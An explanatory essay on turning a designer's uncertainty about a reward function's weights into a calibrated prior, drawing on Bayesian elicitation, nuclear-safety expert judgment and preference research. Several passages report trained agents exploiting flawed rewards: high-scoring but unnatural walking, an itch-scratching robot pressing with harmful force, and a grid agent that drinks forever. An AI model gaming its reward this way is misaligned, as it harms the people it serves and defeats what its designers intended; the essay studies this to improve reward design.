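# Turning Designers' Uncertainty about an AI System's Objective into a Calibrated Prior

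## What a prior over objectives is and why a reward learner needs one

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a reward function takes in a record of what happened and returns a numerical score, and training shifts the software towards actions that score well. The software's environment is whatever it acts in, such as a simulated kitchen or a real street. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions. The designer is the person who decides what the system should pursue and writes the reward function.

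To build a reward function, the designer usually picks some measurable features of what happened, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for having language models write and revise reward code, reports that most such code is a weighted sum and that later rounds of revision mainly change the weights. Its example is a robot arm that has to lift a cube, with one term for reaching the cube, one for lifting it, and one for holding it up.

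They also distinguish the reward function from the task objective, which is the behaviour the designer intends, and their results show why this is necessary. On two tasks, walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward function, but the only two raters, both authors, found all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped along facing backwards scored about as well, though it clearly wasn't walking. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch earned a high reward while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

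### A delivery robot and its designer

Consider a robot that carries parcels along pavements. Its designer cares about speed and about near misses with pedestrians, and she writes:

reward = −(seconds of delay) − 60 × (near misses)

The designer penalizes each near miss as much as 60 seconds of delay. This trade-off rate, *w*, is the delay she would accept to avoid one near miss. She probably had no specific basis for 60. She wanted a penalty large enough to matter but small enough that the parcels still arrive, and a minute was a round number.

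The reward she has written is a draft reward, which the technical literature calls a proxy reward. The intended objective is the one she would endorse after enough reflection and testing, and its *w* may be quite different. Suppose a shortcut past a school gate saves 90 seconds and brings, on average, one extra near miss. With *w* at 60, the robot takes the shortcut. If the intended *w* is above 90, it should have gone round.

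She is not certain that 60 is right. Suppose she gives it a probability of one half and gives 20 and 180 a quarter each. This is a crude probability distribution over objectives, and it contains information that the draft reward leaves out.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Statisticians have standard names for the parts of this. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, defines the prior as the probability distribution for a model's parameters before the study, the likelihood as the quantitative relationship between those parameters and the data, and the posterior as the distribution after the study. In reward learning, which means inferring a reward function from human input such as comparisons, demonstrations or corrections, the parameters are the weights and the data are the feedback.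 Bayes' rule joins the parts. As Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, write it, with θ for the parameters and *y* for the observations:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

The learner multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of what happened under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The designer watches recordings of two trips, one through the shortcut and one around it, and says which she prefers. She picks the slower, safer one. People answer such questions imperfectly, so each candidate value of *w* makes her answer more or less likely, but not certain. The probabilities in the table are invented but reasonable.

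| *w* (seconds per near miss) | Her prior | Chance she picks the slow trip | Posterior | Prior from the draft reward alone | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 180 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

One answer moves the average of her distribution from 80 seconds to 125. The last two columns show what the same answer does to a learner that starts from the draft reward and nothing else. Handing over a single fixed function amounts to a prior with zero spread, whether or not anyone calls it a prior: all the probability sits on 60. Every other candidate starts at zero, and zero times anything is zero. She could pick the slow trip a thousand times, and the learner would have only one explanation available, that she keeps making mistakes. (Inverse reward design escapes this by treating the 60 as evidence about *w*, where the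 plain learner treats it as *w* itself.)

A prior that is merely too narrow does a milder version of the same damage. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning under uncertainty, gives the arithmetic for a bell-curve prior on a reward. Let the prior have mean μ₀ and precision τ₀, where precision is one divided by the variance, and let *n* observations with average r̂ each have precision τ. The posterior mean is then

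(τ₀ μ₀ + n τ r̂) / (τ₀ + n τ)

which is an average of the prior's centre and the data, weighted by precision. Put the robot's numbers in. Suppose the intended rate is 120, and suppose, to keep the sums easy, that each piece of feedback is a noisy direct reading of it with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. A designer who starts at 60 with a standard deviation of 30 reaches 105 after twelve readings that average 120. One who starts at 60 with a standard deviation of 5 has got to about 65, and needs 432 readings to reach 105. As the standard deviation shrinks to nothing, so does the pull of the data.

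A wide enough prior often avoids these problems because feedback swamps it. The FDA notes that vague priors tend to have little effect on the final conclusions, but that when the data carry little information about a particular parameter, a vague prior can put probability on values everyone knows to be unlikely and change the estimate considerably. The weight on near misses seems to be such a parameter, because a designer may review hundreds of ordinary deliveries and only a handful in which anyone jumped out of the way. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that updating alone does not guarantee that a badly chosen prior stops mattering soon enough for the problem at hand.

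Some reward learners already reason this way. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) scores the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning by setting a prior over "reward hypotheses" and averaging over those that remain plausible. In practice, a handful of separate reward models represent the hypotheses. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a common design in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and the prior on every weight is a bell curve centred on zero. That default is sensible when the features are a language model's internal numbers, because no designer could have an opinion about them. For the robot, the same prior would give even odds that near misses are good, although the designer knows they are bad and would only need to be asked.

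### Centre, spread and calibration

It is worth asking her for a better number than 60, because that would improve the centre of the prior, but the spread affects what the system does even when the centre stays the same. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this on a small grid. The reward is known for every tile except one, for which the learner's prior has mean −1 and standard deviation 10. After learning, a planner that uses only the average reward goes through the unknown tile, because it values that route at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2. A planner that also uses the spread, by subtracting two standard deviations from the average, values the route through the unknown tile at only 2.7, so it takes the detour.

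A spread is useful only if we can trust it, and we test that by checking whether the person who gave it is calibrated. A quantile is a value with a stated probability that the truth lies below it. Someone is calibrated if the truth falls below her 5% quantiles about 5% of the time, below her 50% quantiles about half the time, and likewise for other percentages. Suppose the designer gives 5% and 95% quantiles for twenty quantities that her team will soon measure, such as how long the robot waits at a given crossing or how many near misses it has in a week of trials. If she is calibrated, about eighteen of the twenty results will fall inside her ranges, with one or so below and one or so above. If only eleven do, she is overconfident, meaning that her ranges are too narrow.

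Calibration describes a series of answers, so a single miss is almost no evidence of poor calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated person's 90% ranges miss the true value about one time in ten. Anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, such as zero to a million, so a fair test has to reward narrow ranges as well as calibration, as the statistician Roger Cooke's scoring method does.

### Where structured expert judgment comes from

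The problem of giving a best guess without its uncertainty became acute in nuclear safety. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that in the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission obtained two estimates of the chance of a major reactor accident. One was no more than once in 500 years of operation, and the other was between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion per reactor year. The Commission published neither. Its large 1975 study, WASH-1400, was the first to use expert judgments extensively, according to Goossens and Cooke in *Expert judgement*, and it attached error bands to its results. Two later reviews differed on its central estimate, but both found the bands too narrow. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a group of physicists and engineers, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), could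 not tell whether the probability given for a core melt was too high or too low, but wrote, "we are certain that the error bands are understated." A contractor's study, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the central estimate was most likely twelve times too pessimistic and that the bands were too small by a factor of 13.

*Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes a large nuclear project that first relied mainly on its own staff and started again after strong criticism from reviewers. The second time, it trained outside experts in probability, helped them break questions into parts, interviewed them one at a time and documented the results. About 40 experts gave roughly 1,000 distributions, and the reviewers liked this attempt much better. Their approval doesn't show that the distributions were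 accurate. To measure accuracy, organisers can add seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know but the experts do not. Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016) used them in *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*. They asked 72 experts for 5%, 50% and 95% points on how much of various diseases people catch from food, and weighted each expert by performance on ten to twelve seed questions. Expert elicitation is newer and less strict in drug trials. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, found 41 publications between 1996 and 2024 that described elicited priors in enough detail to study. Over half used some version of SHELF, a protocol from Sheffield, but only 22 reported training the experts.

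Such a procedure, a planned way of expressing a person's uncertainty as a distribution, is usually called elicitation. It is worth the trouble because simply asking people for a number fails. In *Formal Expert Judgement*, Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin (2005) warn that people are unused to stating uncertainty as probability, and that their ordinary ways of reasoning bias the number they produce. Goossens and Cooke point out that a best guess also leaves out how far the truth might plausibly lie from it.

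### From facts to objectives

All of these experts were answering questions of fact, such as whether a reactor core will melt or how many days a drug takes off an illness. Simola and colleagues separate factual judgments, which can be proved right or wrong, from value judgments, which rest on preferences, priorities and trade-offs. The designer's 60 seconds is a trade-off, so it is a value judgment. The closest thing in medicine to *w* is a set of "utility weights", but Morgan and colleagues excluded studies that elicit them from their review, which was reasonable for their purpose.

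There are reasons to doubt that the methods carry over. Goossens and Cooke say that a problem suits expert judgment only if relevant theories and measurements exist, and they define uncertainty as something that observation removes. It isn't clear what observation would remove the designer's uncertainty about *w*, or whether *w* has a true value at all. People may also agree less about values than about facts. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 when they judged whether a robot had completed its task, but only at 0.54 when they judged whether it had done so in the way they expected.

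But Goossens and Cooke do not require that anyone measure the quantity itself. In practice, nobody can measure how far a toxic plume has spread 50 kilometres from its source, but we can still take experts' estimates of it seriously because the spread at one kilometre is measurable and bears on the answer. The designer's verdicts on recorded trips are also measurable and bear on *w*. The question is whether that is enough for these procedures to do for objectives what they do for facts, and turn a tentative 60 into a distribution whose stated confidence is justified.

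## Choosing a quantity that can be asked about and checked

A reward weight has no meaning apart from the other weights, so it is a poor question to ask the delivery robot's designer how sure she is of the 60-point penalty for a near miss. If she multiplies the whole reward function by ten, the penalty becomes 600, but the robot behaves exactly as before because the ranking of routes doesn't change. If she measures delay in minutes instead of seconds, the same objective has a penalty of 1. When she says the weight could be anywhere from 50 to 500, she may be unsure what she wants or may have forgotten which units the code uses.

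A subtler problem is that weights can depend on the range of each feature. Engineers often rescale features to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that on the robot's current streets a trip can bring up to 600 seconds of delay and up to three near misses. After rescaling, delay has a weight of 600 and near misses have a weight of 180, so the designer appears to care more than three times as much about speed as about safety. In a quieter district, where no trip has more than one near miss, the weight on near misses drops to 60, even though she still considers one near miss as bad as 60 seconds of delay. The question "How important is safety compared with speed?" has the same problem, because the answer depends on how much of each is at stake.

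The designer has watched robots brake, swerve and arrive late, but she has never observed a weight. Weights are latent variables, Mikkola and colleagues' term for variables that exist only within a model.

The trade-off rate *w* avoids the problem of scale by stating how many seconds a near miss is worth, but it is still vague. In *Regulation under Uncertainty* (2006), the policy analyst Granger Morgan uses the clairvoyant test, under which a probability is meaningful only if someone who knew everything could look up the answer without asking what the question meant. "The retail price of gasoline in 2008" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask about the place, time of year and octane. "Seconds per near miss" also fails, at least until the designer defines a near miss, for instance as passing within 30 centimetres of someone at more than a metre per second.

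### Parameters and observable consequences

Statisticians had the same difficulty with ordinary models. They distinguish structural elicitation, in which the interviewer asks about a model's parameters, from predictive elicitation, in which the interviewer asks about outcomes the expert could observe. As Mikkola and colleagues recount, Joseph Kadane and his co-authors wrote in 1980 that even experienced observers have trouble with questions about parameters. In 1998, Kadane and Lara Wolfson reported some agreement among statisticians that experts should assess only observable quantities. They made an exception for fields such as economics, where experts are used to thinking about parameters.

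Bockting (2026), in *Simulation-based expert prior elicitation*, agrees that predictive questions are usually better but would not rule out asking about parameters directly, because an expert may know a parameter from earlier experiments. A designer who has already tuned *w* on three robots may know it this way.

*Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* describes how health economists handle this. Their models require the probability that a patient's condition changes in a given period. Doctors don't observe that probability directly, so the economists can instead ask them for the average time until the change, or for the proportion of patients who change within some number of years. If the yearly probability is constant, an average of five years implies that it is 0.2 and that about 49% of patients change within three years (1 − 0.8³). An analyst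 can therefore ask both questions and check whether the answers agree.

The interviewer can ask about an objective's observable consequences in several ways. She can ask directly for a trade-off rate, such as how much longer the trip could take before the designer would rather have had the near miss. The answer is informative because it is close to the parameter, but most people have never thought in those terms. She can also show two recorded trips and ask which is better. This question is much easier to answer, but each answer narrows *w* only a little. Bockting describes the general problem that the quantities that best constrain a model are often the hardest for experts to interpret.

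Or she can ask the designer for an acceptable outcome rate, such as the number of near misses to tolerate per thousand deliveries. To convert the answer into a value of *w*, the team has to train or simulate the robot at several values and record what happens. Suppose that *w* = 60 produces nine near misses per thousand deliveries, and *w* = 120 produces four but slows deliveries. A designer who sees both results and chooses four is acting as if *w* were nearer 120. A designer who hasn't seen the delays might well say "none", which the robot can achieve only by making no deliveries. The conversion holds only for the simulated streets, because *w* = 60 might already produce four near misses on emptier pavements.

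### Working back from answers to weights

To get a distribution from comparisons, the interviewer asks for a probability: after you have reviewed a month of footage, how likely is it that you will prefer the slow trip to the shortcut? The designer's prior on *w* and her answer are connected by a sum over the candidate values:

p(she picks the slow trip) = Σ p(she picks the slow trip | *w*) × p(*w*)

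With continuous values, the sum becomes an integral. The left-hand side is the prior predictive distribution, which is easy to calculate from a prior. Given her rough prior on 20, 60 and 180, and the earlier chances for the shortcut that saves 90 seconds, she should expect to pick the slow trip with probability 0.025 + 0.15 + 0.225 = 0.40.

Elicitation is harder because the analyst has to work backwards from her answer, 40%, to the prior, and many priors fit that answer. A second comparison, in which the shortcut saves only 40 seconds, helps to distinguish between them. We assume that her chances of picking the slow trip are now 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95 for the three rates.

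| Probabilities on 20, 60 and 180 | Picks the slow trip when the shortcut saves 90 seconds | Picks the slow trip when it saves 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 40% | 66% |
| 0, 0.83, 0.17 | 40% | 74% |
| 0.625, 0, 0.375 | 40% | 54% |

With three candidates, two answers are enough to fix the prior, since the probabilities must add up to one. But a small change in one answer can change the prior a lot. If she answers 40% and 70%, the prior puts 66% on a rate of 60, but if she changes the second answer to 60%, it puts only 24% there. Few people can tell whether they feel 60% or 70% sure. Mathematicians call such problems ill-posed, and Mikkola and colleagues note that analysts need extra assumptions to solve them, such as requiring the prior to be smooth or to belong to a standard family.

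The analyst also has to know how inconsistent the designer's choices are. Suppose a designer is certain that *w* is 60. By the figures above, she still expects to pick the slow trip 30% of the time when the shortcut saves 90 seconds, because people are inconsistent. An analyst who assumed she never makes mistakes would read this as a 30% chance that *w* exceeds 90, and would record doubt she doesn't have. For ordinary statistical models, Kadane and Robert Winkler proposed asking about an average and dealing with the scatter separately. Here the interviewer could ask which trip the designer would pick more often in twenty such comparisons, then measure her inconsistency by showing her the same pair twice on different days.

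Researchers increasingly use simulation for the whole calculation. In *elicito*, Bockting and Bürkner's (2025) software package, the analyst chooses a model and a form for the prior, such as a bell curve on the logarithm of *w*. The program draws values from a trial prior, simulates the answers they imply, measures the gap between those and the expert's real answers, and adjusts the prior to shrink the gap. It repeats this until the gap stops shrinking. Mikkola and colleagues describe a method even closer to the robot's case, in which experts judged which of two simulated outcomes was more realistic and a classifier learned the plausible parameter values from their choices.

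Because many priors may fit the expert's answers equally well, Bockting and Bürkner recommend running the search from several starting points and reviewing the results with her. If some of the priors look absurd to her, she hasn't answered enough questions. They also warn that when the answers contain too little information, the spread of the fitted prior can collapse towards zero. The learner would then receive a confident prior that nobody believed. Bockting describes a useful safeguard from other researchers, which is to choose the prior with the larger variance when several fit the answers equally well.

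### Three candidates for the truth

Suppose the questions have gone well, and the designer's 5% and 95% points for *w* are 30 and 200. To judge whether she is calibrated, someone has to establish the true value of *w*. Seed questions help only if their true answers are the same kind of quantity as *w*.

The right value of *w* depends partly on empirical facts. Suppose she would accept 100,000 seconds of delay, spread over many parcels, to prevent one injury, and thinks that one near miss in 2,000 ends in an injury. The risk of injury then accounts for 50 of her 60 seconds, and the fright accounts for the other 10. If hospital records show that the rate is one in 500, her *w* should rise to 210, even though her values have not changed. Ordinary expert elicitation can deal with the injury rate, but the dispute is about how many seconds of delay to accept to prevent an injury (her 100,000) and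 a fright (her 10).

One candidate for the true value of *w* is the designer's later considered judgment. She reviews footage for six weeks, argues with colleagues, walks the route, and states *w* again. If she settles on 110, her original range contained the true value. By this standard, she errs when she fails to foresee where her own thinking will lead. Of the candidates, this judgment is the closest to the intended objective. Its weakness is that she is both the forecaster and the judge. She may give a similar answer only because she remembers her first one, and she decides when she has reflected enough.

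Another quantity is the behaviour she endorses in environments she had not considered. The team simulates the robot in a hospital forecourt, and she approves or rejects what it does there. Suppose she rejects every policy with *w* below 240. Her range for *w* was wrong for this environment, even if she still thinks 110 is right for ordinary pavements, because she failed to anticipate how her objective would carry over. She may also object to something unrelated to *w*, such as the robot keeping a wheelchair user waiting at a ramp. No value of *w* could then have been correct, because the reward function has no term for it. She can still be calibrated about how often she will approve of the robot's behaviour, but the result depends on which environments the team picks, and a team can pick easy ones.

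The verdict of the people affected is a third candidate. Say that a survey finds a median *w* of 400 among pedestrians and 45 among people waiting for parcels. The designer's range caught the customers' figure and missed the pedestrians'. By this standard she can know her own mind perfectly and still be wrong. Her range becomes an ordinary forecast about a survey, which makes it easy to score, but only after somebody has decided whom to survey and how much each group should count. It may also be a forecast of something other than the intended objective, unless on reflection she would defer to the pedestrians. (When several designers disagree, the team faces a similar choice about whose judgment counts.)

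The same range can therefore be a hit or a miss depending on the standard, so the interviewer has to settle on one before asking. The question "What is the right *w*?" fails the clairvoyant test, but "What *w* will you state after six weeks of review?" passes it. For the intended objective, the natural standard is the designer's later judgment. Her verdicts in new environments are probably the best evidence of that judgment, because she can judge hundreds of simulated trips but settles on a final *w* only once.

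### The case against probabilities for values

Morgan and Henrion (1990), in *The Nature and Sources of Uncertainty*, accept that besides being uncertain about the world "we may be uncertain about what we like". But they advise varying value parameters, such as a discount rate or the money value of a life saved, to see how the decision changes, rather than giving them probabilities. A decision maker who learns that whether to take the school-gate shortcut depends on whether *w* is above 90 can then think about that question. If an analyst averages over a distribution instead, the decision maker sees only a recommendation and not the value judgment inside it.

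That is good advice when a person will look at the result and make the decision, but a delivery robot makes thousands of choices that nobody reviews. Running it with *w* at 20, 60 and 180 gives the designer a useful comparison of three policies, but one of them (or some mixture) has to be deployed. If she refuses to give probabilities, the engineer will pick a value anyway, and the learner will again have a prior with no spread.

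A deeper objection is that there may be nothing to be uncertain about. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised it in the title of a 1991 article, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" On his account, people have ready answers to familiar questions, but for unfamiliar ones they may have only some basic values, from which they must work out an answer on the spot. Paul Slovic reviews the experiments behind this view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), and he thinks the evidence mostly favours the idea that preferences don't exist until people are asked about them.

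The best-known evidence comes from pairs of gambles. In a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. People split about evenly when choosing between them. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the riskier one, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer one. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit the finding by testing thirteen possible objections, including the suspicion that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted.

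Slovic reports that a later study with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that 90% of the reversals arose because choosing and pricing gave different answers about the same bets. Circular preferences accounted for only 10%. The effect also occurs without gambling. People chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but put the higher price on the later payment 75% of the time.

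For *w*, asking the designer for a number of seconds is like asking for a price, and asking which trip is better is asking for a choice. If one method suggests 50 and the other 120, neither is obviously the real figure, and whether she counts as calibrated will depend on which one the organisers use for scoring. Expert judgments about facts are less exposed to this problem. An expert may also make up her probability on the spot, but whether the reactor core melts doesn't depend on how anyone phrases the question.

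Still, we can forecast things that do not exist yet. An election forecast is meaningful even when many voters have yet to make up their minds. If the organisers fix the review procedure in advance, including the footage, the time allowed and the form of the final question, then the resulting *w* is a definite quantity that the designer can be right or wrong about. There is also some evidence that preferences settle. Slovic cites two studies that finally eliminated the reversals, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But he doesn't claim that the remaining preferences were the real ones, and penalties may just teach people to be consistent.

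A drawback of this reply is that calibration then holds only relative to a procedure. Two teams could follow different procedures, arrive at different values of *w*, and both be calibrated. If different ways of asking give 50 and 120, the prior should be wide enough to include both.

### The case for

Decision theorists have put probabilities on utilities for about half a century. In the 1970s Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed adaptive utility, in which a decision maker doesn't fully know her own utility function, holds a prior over it, and updates the prior when she experiences the consequences of her choices, much as a diner learns whether he likes a dish by eating it. In 2000 the computer scientists Urszula Chajewska and Daphne Koller treated utilities as random variables and estimated their distribution from the utilities many other people had already given, which supplies a base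 rate. A company with records of the *w* that each of thirty earlier designers settled on could use their distribution as a starting prior for a new designer, and could check how often new designers' *w* fell in its tails.

Craig Boutilier pointed out in 2003 that when there is a distribution over utility functions, the natural rule for choosing an option gives results that depend on how the functions are scaled. The rule, which he called maximising expected expected utility, is to average each option's expected utility over the distribution and choose the highest. For example, suppose the designer's prior is on 20, 60 and 180, and a shortcut saves 60 seconds but causes one near miss. Measured in seconds, the shortcut's advantage is 60 − *w*, which averages −20, so the robot should go round. If each candidate reward function is instead divided by its own *w*, the penalty for a near miss is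 always 1, and each candidate still ranks every route as before. But the shortcut's advantage is now 60/*w* − 1, which averages about +0.33, so the robot should take the shortcut.

So the arbitrary scale of rewards, which made the raw weight a bad thing to ask about, is also a problem when averaging over weights. Someone has to decide what stays fixed across the candidates. For the robot, it seems reasonable to fix the weight on a second of delay, because the designer's doubts are mostly about near misses, but this is an extra assumption that she should confirm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), every true reward lies between −1 and 1. A limit like this keeps any one candidate from dominating the average just because its rewards are large, but many different scalings would satisfy it.

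The most direct defence of a distribution over objectives is in a later paper by the same researchers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty a designer might have. Empirical uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the world, while specification uncertainty comes from not having spent the time and effort to write something down. Even a designer who understood an environment perfectly would need a long time to describe it in Python, for example, and until she started she would not know exactly which program she would end up with. They hold that all uncertainty about the reward function is specification uncertainty, and assume that the designer could specify her own preferences given enough time.

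On this view, the designer's uncertainty about *w* resembles a schoolchild's uncertainty about the product of two long numbers. No experiment would settle it, but there is an answer, and the child can be well or badly calibrated about it before doing the calculation. In the same way, the designer's stated uncertainty can be scored against her later judgment. The analogy conflicts with Slovic's experiments, which suggest that preferences often depend on how they are elicited, whereas the product is the same whichever method the child uses. Marklund and colleagues assume, without arguing for it, that the designer's preferences already exist and can be written down. The assumption seems safest where different ways of asking give her roughly the same *w*, which a team can check.

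### Whose uncertainty the prior expresses

In an appendix, Marklund and colleagues ask whether the prior expresses the designer's uncertainty or the agent's. They want to know when agents cause catastrophes, so they evaluate the agent against the beliefs of the designer or of some third party. They argue that a prior the designer puts into an agent is part of the agent's algorithm, and so part of what they are evaluating, which means it makes little sense to evaluate the agent relative to it. Many researchers take the prior to be the agent's, as Marklund and colleagues did earlier in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, where the true reward is random because the agent does not know it.

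An elicited prior first expresses the designer's uncertainty, and can be tested by checking whether her ranges contain the true value as often as she says they will. Once the team loads it into the learner, it becomes a setting, which is judged by how the robot behaves. The team might sensibly change the prior before loading it, for example by widening her range from 30–200 to 15–400 to allow for overconfidence. It should then keep both versions. Scoring the designer on the wider range would give her credit for the team's caution, and judging the robot only by its own prior would hide any mistake in that prior.

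## How designers misstate what they want

The designer's range of 30 to 200 seconds covers her doubts about near misses, which she remembered to include. Her draft reward has no term for noise at night or for blocking a wheelchair ramp. Leaving out a term is equivalent to a prior that puts probability 1 on a weight of zero, so feedback about noise can never change that weight, however honestly she states her range for *w*.

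### Objectives that nobody wrote down

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school and list every objective relevant to the choice. The students then read a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, matched these to the objectives they had listed, and ranked their top ten. On average, the 62 students who filled in the forms correctly had listed 7.4 objectives themselves and ticked 13.6 on the master list, but they had listed only 6.0 of the ones they ticked. About 71% had missed at least one of their own top five, and 10% had missed their most important one.

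Ticking a box is easy, so the students may have ticked objectives they didn't much care about. Two later studies make this less likely. In one, 70 students ranked their objectives a week later, by which time they were less likely to remember which ones they had listed themselves. Even so, 35% had failed to list the one they ranked first. In the other, 28 students who were looking for summer internships had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through. They still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked. They rated the missed ones 6.8 out of 9 for importance, against 7.4 for the ones they had listed and 2.9 for a bogus objective the researchers had added.

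The master list may have created some of these preferences on the spot, as Slovic's work would suggest, and this possibility is harder to rule out. It matters less for the robot, because the intended objective is what the designer would endorse after reflection, and reading a list is a way of reflecting.

Executives are no better at listing their objectives. Keeney interviewed 12 leaders of Seagate Software for about an hour each, prompted them with categories, and let them amend their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the group agreed that it represented what the company wanted. On average, an executive had named 36% of them.

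Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for prompts that help people think of more objectives. They asked 295 MBA students to list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 each on average, and then each received one of six requests for more.

| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
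| Warning that people usually list under half, then "add any" | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then "add at least three" | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then "add at least six" | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then "add at least nine" | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning accounted for most of the difference, and students rated the added objectives as highly as their first ones. But the table gives the number of lines written, and people can write more lines by splitting one objective into three. In another of the 2010 experiments, students who saw category headings from the start wrote more lines than students who didn't (12.7 against 9.2) but missed just as many objectives on the master list.

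Students who saw four sample objectives before writing their own missed 10.8 objectives, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. Bond and colleagues suspect that the examples anchored the first group. A draft reward with two terms works like a list of two examples, so the interviewer should ask for the designer's objectives before either of them looks at the draft.

Comparing behaviours that score the same also reveals gaps in a reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the simplest driving rewards penalize only collisions, so a trip full of near misses scores as well as a safe one, though anyone who watched both would notice the difference.

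Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, automate this kind of comparison for rubrics, the lists of criteria that language models use to grade work. In their example, a rubric requires a column of correct totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers, which won't update, yet both get full marks. When they revised rubrics using attempts from three families of models, the rubrics' coverage of the required fixes rose from 38.5% to 48.6% on 27 tasks. Revising with a single attempt brought no such gain. But some revised rubrics allowed a mistake that all three models had made. The robot's designer should therefore watch policies that behave quite differently, with measurements shown beside the video for anything she can't see, such as noise levels.

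### Rewards that encode a different task

A designer can have the right objectives in mind and still write a reward for something else. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, spend an hour on a toy problem.

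An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function was just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted one that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts, meaning that the best policy for the reward was not the best policy for the task.

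Participants misstated what they wanted mainly because they scored each state on its own, whereas the learner adds up rewards over time. About 83% ranked the four states by how good each was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. Under these rewards, the agent does best to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look sensible.

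By a rough calculation, an agent can earn more per step by staying at the water than by walking to distant food. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid. An agent that never leaves the water earns up to 0.3 per step. An agent that reaches the food before getting thirsty earns 2.7 on the way, about 10 while it eats, and −9 on the thirsty walk back, for a total of about 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. On about six trips in ten, the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food.

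The delivery robot's designer would make the same mistake if she added a point for every second the robot spends giving way. The robot could then earn the most points by finding a busy crossing and giving way all day.

One remedy is to reward changes instead of states. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which trains agents to carry out long visual tasks, includes a proof about rewards that depend on progress before and after each step. Such a reward pays nothing for going round in a loop if and only if it has the form

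reward = h(progress after) − h(progress before)

for some function *h*. Around any loop, the differences cancel. If the designer instead pays for the level of progress at every step, an agent that sits at 80% for 20 steps collects 16 points, while one that advances evenly to completion collects only 10.5. For the robot, she could pay for each metre gained towards the door and charge the same for each metre lost.

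Booth and colleagues also found that participants overfitted their rewards, tuning them to one learning algorithm at the expense of others. This finding covers only the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had tried and dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 in favour of one that scored 1,031 under the same algorithm.

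The researchers told participants that they would train each submission with the participant's own algorithm and pay a bonus for the ten best results, so participants had little reason to care about other algorithms. But the dependence on the algorithm also appeared in a test with no bonus. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did when trained on them, then repeated the ranking after changing only the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07.

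This matters when a team treats the draft as evidence. If the designer raised the penalty from 30 to 60 because training kept stalling, the 60 is evidence about the algorithm and only weak evidence about *w*. She should write one reward for the task and another to help the learner, as Booth and colleagues recommend, and note why she changed each number.

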